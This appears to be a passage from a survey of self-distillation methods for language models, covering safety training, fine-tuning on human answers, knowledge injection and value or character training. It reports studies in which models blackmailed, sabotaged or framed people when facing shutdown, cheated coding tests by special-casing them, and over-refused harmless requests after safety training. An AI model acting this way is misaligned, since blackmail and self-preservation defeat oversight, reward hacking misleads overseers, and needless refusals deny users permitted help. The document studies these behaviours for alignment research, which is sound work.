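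| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 79.3 / 84.3 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

The largest safety gains over ThinkSafe were 8.85 points on R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 on Qwen3-0.6B. The gains over the external teacher on these models were 9.7 and 17.2 points. All methods drew requests from the same dataset and updated all of the student's weights, but the external teacher was far larger than any student.

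Compute was not matched either. In a similar comparison on Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that on-policy self-distillation took 37.2 hours, while ThinkSafe took about three, including the time to generate its data. Fu and colleagues also searched for a good prompt, while ThinkSafe used a standard one, so part of the gain may come from the prompt rather than from on-policy training.

Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to where the teacher and student disagree. The two diverged most in the first ten tokens, at words such as "Sure" and "Here" that begin a compliant answer. Fine-tuning on whole responses gives those words no special weight. This explanation fits the finding that attacks forcing a model to begin with a compliant phrase never worked on the trained 1.7B and 8B Qwen models. However, against an attacker that kept revising its request, the on-policy students did worse than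 ThinkSafe's on three of the five models.

### Later comparisons

An on-policy safety teacher may be unable to make a response safe once the student has written much of it. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often a prompted teacher could finish a response safely after the student had written the beginning. The rate fell steeply as the student's part grew longer. They therefore began with attempts of 128 tokens and allowed longer ones only when the teacher could finish at least 75% of them safely.

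They also trained only on tokens where the teacher's preferred word suggested more caution than the student's, such as "check" rather than "make". This left about seven tokens per attempt for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with about 650 in ordinary on-policy self-distillation. Another language model compiled the word lists, so the method still had some outside help.

Liu and colleagues reran the earlier methods alongside their own. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests handled safely, the percentage of harmless requests refused, and average reasoning accuracy.

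| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| External teacher (STAR-1) | 88.3 / 22.8 / 57.3 | 92.8 / 13.2 / 72.6 | 92.0 / 29.2 / 66.3 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
| On-policy with a selected prompt | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
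| *EOPSA* | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

The external teacher looks better here than in the ThinkSafe comparison. On two of the three models, its students handled far more harmful requests safely than ThinkSafe's did. But they also refused up to 29% of harmless requests, so which method is better depends on how much a developer minds needless refusals. The methods also used different training data, and the newest method used much less.

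The best-matched safety comparison uses models that take images as well as text. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) took 4,055 training inputs from a dataset whose responses were written by a stronger model, and had the student write its own responses to the same inputs. They used the same fine-tuning recipe for both sets of responses. The comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the responses, because the teacher was stronger and had its own style and threshold for refusing, and because special prompts guided the student's responses to unsafe inputs.

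LLaVA-CoT refused 55.9% of harmless requests after training on its own data, compared with 71.7% after training on the outside teacher's data. Attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time after self-training and 2.8% after training on the teacher's data. In one case, the externally taught model would not say whether "Shoot!!" was a safe caption for a picture of a basketball game. A second student, R1-OneVision, also refused fewer harmless requests when trained on its own data (58.7% versus 69.5%), but attacks on it succeeded more often (2.6% versus 1.3%). Both self-taught students still refused far more harmless requests than before training, when the rates were 31% and 33%.

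### When each teacher does better

A self-teacher needs a prompt that brings out the skill, and even a single model can have such a prompt for some inputs but not others. When Yousaf and colleagues told LLaVA-CoT to refuse harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 55.6% to zero for requests in text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% for requests in images. They needed separate prompts for the reasoning and the final answer to produce good training data. Without any guidance, the self-taught student still gave in to 51.4% of attacks. An external teacher has the advantage when the student has had no earlier safety training. Lee and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe may fail on such a model because there may be nothing for the prompt to bring out.

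A much more skilled external teacher has more to teach, but the student may be unable to learn it. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eleven teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's solutions. A 14B student averaged 77.1% on four tests after learning from the 671B DeepSeek-R1 and 76.8% after learning from Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A 3B student averaged 29.6% with DeepSeek-R1 and 33.3% with the 4B teacher. This is stronger evidence about size than most comparisons offer, because the training problems were the same for every teacher and the scores for each teacher-student pair are averages of three runs.

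The style of the solutions also affected how much students learned. Solutions by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were worse training data for every student than those by the 4B Qwen model, although gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher on the tests itself. A 7B Qwen2.5 student learned most from solutions that were moderately surprising to it, and less from more predictable ones by two other teachers.

Yang and colleagues capture this balance by dividing the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their surprisals:

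ratio = Σ rank(token) / Σ [−ln p(token)]

A token's rank is 1 if it is the student's most likely choice, 2 if it is the next most likely, and so on. A low ratio means that the student assigns the text a low probability, but each token is among its top candidates. Across the five students, this ratio predicted training results well, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value.

A self-teacher's text is usually similar to what the student would write, which protects existing skills but can leave the student little to learn. This suits safety training, where a small change at the start of an answer may be enough, better than hard mathematics, unless the prompt supplies a method that the student can follow but would seldom choose. No study here gives the same solution to a self-teacher and a separate model of the same size, then trains students on equal compute, so it is hard to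 separate the benefit of shared weights from that of a better prompt.

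## Comparison with human-labelled fine-tuning

People who write or judge training answers can supply information and judgments that no prompt can get from the model. They may know facts from after its training ended, such as which regions an earthquake hit last month. They may also disagree with the model, as a nurse might about whether a reply to a frightened patient is too blunt. On some questions, they have the authority to decide the right answer. For example, a shop sets its own refund policy, so a model cannot work it out by reasoning about refunds.

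### What human answers cost

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) points out that written-out reasoning is expensive to collect from people. The quality of human labels is also uneven, as with the workers described earlier who rewarded evasive answers.

Training on text from another source can also damage a model's other abilities. Suppose a person's answer uses "mass" where the model would usually write "weight". Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of "weight" towards zero, though either word would do. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in a 3B Qwen2.5 model learning to use software tools. They looked at points where the model was unsure of the next token even with the reference answer in its prompt. Fine-tuning raised the average probability of the reference token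 there from 0.10 to 0.94 and lowered the combined probability of the model's five most likely alternatives from 0.88 to 0.05.

Fine-tuning changes weights that other tasks also depend on, so the model can lose skills unrelated to the new data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

### Rewriting the answers first

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had the model put each answer into its own words before training on it:

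1. Show the model the question and the reference answer, with the instruction "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response."
2. For mathematics, check that the new solution reaches the same final answer, and keep the original if it does not.
3. Fine-tune the model on the question and the rewritten answer.

They tested this on Llama-2-7b-chat with several datasets. People wrote the answers in GSM8K and Dolly and most of those in LIMA, while OpenAI models wrote those in Alpaca and most of those in OpenHermes. The table shows how often the model's responses were safe when an attack string followed a harmful request, and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model. All figures are percentages.

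| Training data | Safe under attack, original answers | Safe under attack, rewritten | Preferred, original answers | Preferred, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | – | 66.0 | – |
| GSM8K | 54.8 | 65.6 | 23.4 | 66.7 |
| Dolly | 26.5 | 72.7 | 22.1 | 61.6 |
| LIMA | 58.1 | 78.1 | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| Alpaca | 52.7 | 86.2 | 27.6 | 65.1 |
| OpenHermes | 61.5 | 87.5 | 65.3 | 72.9 |

None of these datasets was meant to make the model less safe. Training on model-written answers also did harm, so the problem is not limited to human writing. Scores on general-knowledge tests barely changed with either kind of answer, which suggests that the model had mostly lost habits of behaviour rather than facts.

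Rewriting did not slow learning much, if at all. Training on GSM8K raised test accuracy from 29.4% to 31.9% with the original solutions and to 34.4% with the rewritten ones. In programming, training on the original answers gave slightly better results (18.9% against 18.3%). When Yang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of answer, forgetting decreased as the share of rewritten ones grew. This supports their explanation, though their safety test relied on keyword matching and fixed attack strings.

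*RAFT* (2026) uses the same rewriting step and adds a filter for changes in meaning. A check like this is important because a model that disagrees with a person's answer may change it to match the model's own opinion. It is harder for a program to tell whether a rewritten reply to a patient has kept the nurse's judgement than to compare the final answers to two sums.

### Learning from a demonstration

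Shenfeld and colleagues kept the demonstration in the teacher's prompt and let the student write the training text. They call the method Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, the same name Yang and colleagues gave to rewriting. The teacher's prompt contains the question, an expert's response as an example, and a request for "a response of your own, including the thinking process". Training follows the on-policy recipe described earlier, with a moving average of the student's weights as the teacher. Their derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice.

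The method depends on a teacher that can use the demonstration without copying it. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples unaided and all of them with the matching demonstration in its prompt. The researchers read fifty of its reasoning traces and found them all valid. The prompted teacher was also closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26.

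The 7B model was trained on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions. Each cell below gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on six tests of earlier abilities, both in per cent.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then a repair stage | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
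| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

In the repair stage, the fine-tuned model learns from its original version on general prompts. Self-distillation learned more than either alternative and forgot less. Fine-tuning did the most damage to the model's ability to follow instructions. After chemistry training, the score on that test fell from 74.3% to 35.3% with fine-tuning and to 66.8% with self-distillation. The researchers chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task, so gentler fine-tuning might have caused less forgetting.

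When one model learned the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills under self-distillation but lost each one under ordinary fine-tuning as training moved to the next. In the tool-use task, training on text that the prompted teacher had written beat fine-tuning on the demonstrations but fell short of on-policy self-distillation, so using the student's own attempts helped.

Self-distillation also helped a model that reasons at length. Fine-tuning Olmo-3-7B-Think on the medical demonstrations, which contained no reasoning traces, cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and its average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%, with an average output of 4,180 tokens. A long-reasoning student can therefore learn from an informed teacher in some subjects, although Kaur and colleagues found losses in competition mathematics.

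Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and needed 2.5 times the computation. Like SDPO, it worked better with larger models. In chemistry, it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3B model, but four points better with the 7B model and seven points better with a 14B model. The researchers had difficulty using it to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. Student models also sometimes began their responses with phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text, but leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

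### A less favourable retest

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with four other models on tool use and three groups of science questions. The figures are average accuracies in per cent. The last column shows results for their own method, which trains on the reference answer but replaces each single correct token with the probabilities from a teacher that has seen the whole answer.

| Model | Untrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | Shenfeld and colleagues' method | Zhu and colleagues' method |
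|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.6 | 68.9 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 |

(For the 3B model, the paper prints an average of 66.4 for the third method, but the four scores it lists average 63.7.)

On-policy self-distillation performed worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all four models. After the tool-use training, it had preserved earlier abilities better than fine-tuning on three of them, but had forgotten more on Qwen3-8B-Base. Llama was one of the three, but it had not learned the new skill, as its tool use fell from 52.6% to 35.1%.

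Some of this fits the original findings, because a 3B model was already too small there and two of the models had no instruction training. The training settings may explain more. Zhu and colleagues used the same number of passes through the data for every method, while Shenfeld and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that theirs benefited from more passes. Neither reason explains well why an instruction-tuned 8B Llama model collapsed. The advantage over fine-tuning therefore looks real for Qwen2.5-7B but has not carried over reliably to other models.

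Zhu and colleagues' method beat fine-tuning by 0.6 to 1.8 points. It leaves some probability on the model's alternatives to the reference token. After training, the model still ranked another token above the reference token at a tenth of the uncertain points. This does no harm if the choice is between "mass" and "weight", but it could if a lawyer had chosen the reference word deliberately.

### New facts from documents

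A document can supply facts without anyone labelling answers. The simplest way to use one is retrieval, in which a program searches a collection and puts relevant passages into the prompt. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) points out that retrieval often fails when a model has just enough knowledge to give a confident wrong answer, because it does not detect that it needs to look anything up. A model trained on the raw text instead may memorise passages without being able to use them.

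In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) had a model write questions about a document and answer them with the document in its prompt. They then trained the student to match the model's token probabilities for those answers without seeing the document. The averages below cover questions about Wikipedia passages, newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews.

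| Method, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no documents | 35.6 |
| Training on the raw text | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own answers | 80.7 |
| Self-distillation | 88.4 |
| Retrieval | 89.2 |
| Self-distillation and retrieval | 90.0 |

Self-distillation nearly matched retrieval here, but questions that required combining facts from two passages were harder. On those questions, self-distillation scored 73.7%, fine-tuning 68.9% and retrieval 79.5%. Combining self-distillation with retrieval raised the score to 82.1%. A 70B teacher produced worse students than the 8B self-teacher on three of the four collections, which Kujanpää and colleagues attribute to the larger model's different style.

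The training still caused forgetting. On a test of academic subjects, the model's score fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with self-distillation and to 31.9% with fine-tuning. When the training also included unrelated instructions, on which the student had to match the original model, the score recovered to 37.2%.

Shenfeld and colleagues used articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after their model's training had ended. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about the articles, and the self-teacher saw both the article and the answer. The indirect questions, such as which countries required humanitarian aid that year, depended on the new facts without naming them.

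| Method | All details correct (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Retrieval that always finds the right article | 91 | 100 |

When the teacher saw only the article, without GPT-5's answers, the student got every detail right 75% of the time, less often than after ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-5's answers were therefore an important part of the supervision.

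Zhu and colleagues again got poor results from this method on recent news. Three models that knew almost nothing about the events reached only 6% to 10% with it, compared with 36% to 48% with fine-tuning. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) explain why it is hard for a model to learn facts from its own attempts. Suppose a document gives a code as ABCD and the student, which has never seen it, writes X first. The teacher can correct the X, but its guidance on the later letters concerns what follows X, so the student gets no practice at continuing from A. It has to learn the code from front to back, and long codes take much longer.

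Reverse KL makes this worse because it is slow to raise the probability of tokens that are unlikely under the student model, and new facts consist largely of such tokens. On biomedical papers, Cho and colleagues measured how highly the right answer ranked among a student's predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the student's own answers scored 0.32 with reverse KL and 0.45 with forward KL. Training on the teacher's answers scored 0.31 and 0.46 respectively, so the loss mattered far more than which model wrote the text. Their own method, in which the teacher takes over where the two models disagree strongly, scored 0.49. Putting the paper in the prompt scored 0.75.

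Shenfeld and colleagues succeeded with news and Zhu and colleagues did not, but both used forward KL, so the loss cannot explain the difference. The teacher's prompt is a more likely cause. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher that sees only the correct answer, and in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests this worked less well than showing the teacher the article.

### Whether human answers can be dropped

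Most of these experiments compare two ways of using the same answers, so they don't show whether a model could do without those answers. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline, for example, was trained to copy the same solutions that their self-teacher saw. Few of the answers were written by people. GPT-4o wrote Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry demonstrations, their tool-use examples come from a dataset of simulated cases, and Kujanpää and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline used text written by the model itself or a larger one. The best evidence about human answers is still Yang and colleagues' work with Dolly, LIMA and GSM8K, which shows that a model can learn from human answers with less damage if it rewrites them first.

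Testing whether human answers are needed would require training one copy of a model on them and another on the model's own prompted answers to the same questions, written without a reference. None of these studies did this. Yang and colleagues came close, and could have done it by leaving the reference out of the rewriting prompt. Without that control, it is unclear how much of the gain on GSM8K came from the human solutions and how much from practice. Principle-Driven Self-Alignment dropped most human answers, but compared the result with assistants built on other base models.

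The experiment would be easiest to run in mathematics, where a program can mark the results. But we would learn little from it about the nurse's reply or the shop's refund policy, where people would have to judge the model's answers even if it had been trained without human ones.

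## Instilling values and safe conduct

There is no answer key for good conduct, and developers cannot write an example for every situation in which a model might deceive someone or do harm. They can instead put principles in the self-teacher's prompt, but the student must then behave well without those principles in its own prompt, including in situations unlike those it trained on.

### Reasons as well as actions

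Anthropic's researchers found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that it is about to be shut down and that the employee in charge is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away.

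Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with three honeypots, traps that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They think this was mainly because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests it had to act on its own with software tools.

They first tried to fix this by having Claude generate many similar traps and training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then tried self-distillation. They added ethical instructions to the system prompt when sampling answers, again kept only the transcripts in which the model behaved well, and deleted the instructions before fine-tuning.

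The rate fell to about 3% with the best instructions, which told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against rules it found unjust while leaving the final decision to people. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

The model behaved well in every transcript in both datasets, but its reasons differed between the two. In one answer written without the instructions, it refused to sabotage a rival boat-inspection system, but wrote mostly about how the rival threatened its own goals. In one written with the instructions, it considered whether to alter performance data, noted that this would be falsifying records, and decided to object through proper channels. These reasons appeared in the visible answers because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning trace.

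Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone. The comparison supports this, but the instructions also made the answers more open and more deferential to people, and either change could have helped by itself.

Training on near-copies of a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such near-copies, and the model then almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the near-copies.

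### Learning by giving advice

The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests allowing fast automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

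Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data. The researchers chose it over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove. The model invented scenarios based on sections of Anthropic's constitution, then drafted and improved the users' questions. It answered each question while prompted to follow the constitution. Finally, a fresh copy of the model read the exchange and the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

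Training on three million tokens of this advice brought the rate down to about 1%, as did training on about 85 million tokens of traps. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. The researchers tried leaving out each of the two rewriting steps.

| Version of the advice dataset | Misaligned choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | about 1 |
| Without rewriting the questions | 2 |
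| Without rewriting the answers | 19 |

The last row is surprising because the model had ethical instructions in its prompt when it wrote those answers. Such instructions had been enough with the traps, but here they had almost no effect until the model revised its answers. A prompted model may therefore not show its best judgement on the first attempt, even when it can improve the answer by revising it. Constitutional AI also relied on a model's ability to improve its own answers.

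Claude Sonnet 4 was both the writer and the student in these experiments, so no stronger model was involved. The outside supervision came from the constitution, the instructions and the researchers' guidance on what made a good question. For its regular training data, Anthropic uses its strongest model at the time for each step, so a smaller Claude model may learn from a larger one.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text about the constitution, including invented blog posts and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the model did not fully adopt these values as its own. It gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

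The researchers acknowledge that they tested a limited set of situations, mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that other companies may get different results. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if reinforcement learning rewards cheating. They also cannot fully explain why some of the methods work.

### Training a model to reason about a policy

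OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a related method that keeps the reasoning trace in the training data. OpenAI used the method on its o-series reasoning models.

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give it a request along with the written safety policy for that type of request, and let it write a reasoning trace and an answer.
3. Have a judge model, which can also see the policy, score the results, and discard the poor ones.
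4. Remove the policy and fine-tune the model on the request, trace and answer.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same judge's scores as the reward.

The traces discuss the policy, so the student learns the policy's content as well as how to apply it. In one example, a user uses a simple letter code to ask how a pornography site could take payments that the police cannot trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. People wrote the policies but did not have to write or label the traces and answers.

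OpenAI reports that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around its rules, and also refused fewer harmless requests. That comparison cannot show how much the method contributed, because o1 also reasons before it answers and GPT-4o does not.

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *SIGMA*. They tried to improve an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, without using a stronger one. They adapted a set of principles from Claude's constitution and had Qwen write its own version of the deliberative alignment data. They also developed a more elaborate method, SIGMA, in which Qwen writes pairs of difficult dilemmas that differ in one important fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action. Qwen also writes a checklist for marking the answers to each dilemma.

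The table shows how often the model chose blackmail, leaking information or murder in tests with fictional scenarios like Anthropic's. All the training used single questions and answers, while the tests had the model act as an agent.

| Training | After fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Self-written deliberative alignment | 11.6 | 25.1 |
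| STAR-1, written by outside models | 27.2 | – |
| SIGMA | 3.8 | 9.0 |

A model can therefore learn much safer conduct from its own reasoning about a written policy. Training on its own data also worked better than training on STAR-1, although STAR-1 had only about 1,900 examples and the model's own data had nearly 15,000. SIGMA did little harm to other abilities. The fine-tuned model lost two to three points on tests of academic knowledge and refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

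Qwen was also the judge, and the experiments show how much depends on what a judge has to work with. When it checked a sample of the deliberative alignment answers against the principles, it approved every one, so the researchers left out the filtering step. For SIGMA's reinforcement learning, they multiplied two scores:

reward = (share of checklist items passed) × (share of the principles' eight sections obeyed)

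An answer that passes four of five checklist items and obeys seven of eight sections of the principles gets a reward of 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70. Rewarding the model on the principles alone made it more willing to carry out harmful requests that involved tools, raising its harm score from 22.6 to 26.7. Using the checklist alone lowered this score to 16.1 but did little to stop blackmail and similar conduct. Only the combined reward improved both the harm score and this conduct.

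### What can go wrong when a model absorbs a policy

A student model may absorb the reasoning and still keep its old behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning generated by larger ones. A safer or larger teacher did not always produce a safer student. Many of the harmful requests that a student handled badly on one attempt received safe responses on most of its eight attempts.

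The unsafe answers were closer to what the student would have written before training, as measured by KL divergence. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore picked, from eight answers, the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by about 28% to 35%, in relative terms, on three tests. So the training had added a safer way of responding without removing the unsafe one.

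A student can also absorb too much caution. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images as well as text, using on-policy self-distillation with a safety constitution in the teacher's prompt. The table compares the trained model's answers with the original model's, and a score of 50 means they were equally good.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
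|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Self-distillation with reverse KL | 64.5 | 25.0 |
| The same, with forward KL added where the teacher is uncertain | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 50.7 |

Self-distillation made the model safer but much less helpful. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model explained the methods and called them abusive. The trained model said it couldn't help and offered to talk about elephant sanctuaries. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, which wrote short, cautious answers when its prompt included the constitution. They also found that reverse KL made the effect stronger. The problem resembles the loss of "wait" and "maybe" in mathematics, since in both cases the student copied a side effect of the prompt along with the intended behavior.

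GRPO looks better in this table, but on another test it cut the share of safe requests the model answered from 95% to 52%, while self-distillation left it at about 97%. Wen and colleagues first fine-tune the teacher on a mixture of cautious and fuller answers, so that the constitution no longer makes it so terse. In their tests on three models, this improved both safety and helpfulness.

### Training a character

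Some developers try to give a model a stable character so that it will behave well in situations that no policy covers. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of this training in *Open Character Training* (2025). They gave three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, eleven characters each, including "loving", "sarcastic" and "misaligned". A hand-written constitution of about ten first-person statements defined each character.

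In the first stage, the teacher was a stronger outside model, GLM-4.5-Air, which answered questions with the constitution in its prompt. The student answered the same questions without the constitution. The student was then trained to favour the teacher's answers over its own through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

In the second stage, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as long encyclopedia entries about its beliefs and values, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on this text. They hoped that the model would fill in details of the character that the constitution left out.

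To test whether the character lasted, they started each conversation with an answer from the original model, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". A separate classifier predicted the character from the reply. Its F1 score combines the share of each character's replies it identifies with the share of its predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | After the outside teacher | After self-reflection as well |
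|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly helped, but it also gave the model 12,000 more training examples. Maiya and colleagues did not compare these examples with an equal amount of extra text from the outside teacher, so the results do not show that self-reflection helped more than extra first-stage training would have.

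A later experiment had the same trained models act as agents, using software tools to carry out a task and then send an email. The same classifier tried to identify the character from the email. It had scored 0.86 to 0.95 on chat, but only 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. Random guessing among the eleven characters would score about 0.09, so the emails still showed some of the character. Self-reflection still helped, since the classifier scored only 0.18 to 0.26 on emails from models that had only the first stage of training.

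The classifier was trained on chat, so it might be less accurate on emails. To check this, the experimenter asked the models to draft an email in an ordinary chat. The score dropped somewhat, but most of the original gap came from working as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues found the same weakness in Claude, whose safety training on chats had not carried over to tool use.

The training can also change values that the constitution was not meant to affect. *Side Effects of Character Training* scored a set of character-trained models against one another's constitutions and found that most had acquired the intended values, but that other values had changed too. The method also works for bad values. Maiya and colleagues' "misaligned" constitution called for plausible advice that might mislead people. The score of the Llama model with this character fell from 67% to 54% on a test of academic knowledge,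 perhaps because the model had learned to give wrong answers.

### How unwanted traits get through

Developers usually remove bad answers before training, but a prompt can influence a model's answers in ways that this filtering misses. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) shows this with programming problems that each included one incorrect test, which a model could pass only by cheating, for example by writing a special case for it.

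The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases, and it cheated 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, checked them with another model and by hand, deleted the instruction, and trained GPT-4o-mini on the 146 examples that remained. The trained model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they trained GPT-4o-mini on honest solutions with the instruction left in, it cheated less.

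The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. In one example, where the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, the trace identifies a test that expects the wrong answer and discusses adding a workaround before the model writes the correct program. About half of the traces mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. Training on these traces without the instruction taught the model to reason about passing the tests even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The researchers did not test this explanation by training on the code alone.

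This is the reverse of the Claude experiment. In both cases, the training data contained only good behaviour, and the deleted prompt's effect on the model's reasons carried over. The same mechanism can be used to improve behaviour. Azarbal describes sampling answers under a prompt that discourages misconduct and then training on them under a prompt that tolerates it, so that the model learns to behave well even when the prompt invites misconduct. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues report that misaligned choices fell further when they placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers during training.

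Filters also miss some bad examples, and a few may be enough to teach a model bad behavior. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight models using reinforcement learning with a flawed reward, and only two learned to cheat. It then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 distilled examples, of which 1.2%, or fewer than 200, showed cheating. This made later cheating much more common, though not in one Llama model.

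### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can pick up a teacher's trait from training text that is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher is told that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any response that contains anything other than these numbers. A student trained on the numbers, without the instruction, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

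The effect matters for self-distillation because, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes, it is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the teacher is the student's starting model with an added prompt, which makes it a self-teacher. One explanation for this case, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), is that the prompt acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity, and the student learns to add similar numbers itself. This would affect its answers on every subject, including those absent from the training data.

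The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. After training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13% when there was none. The untrained model did so 9% of the time. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Hidden transfer is therefore possible in self-distillation but far from certain, and a test without the training system prompt could miss it.

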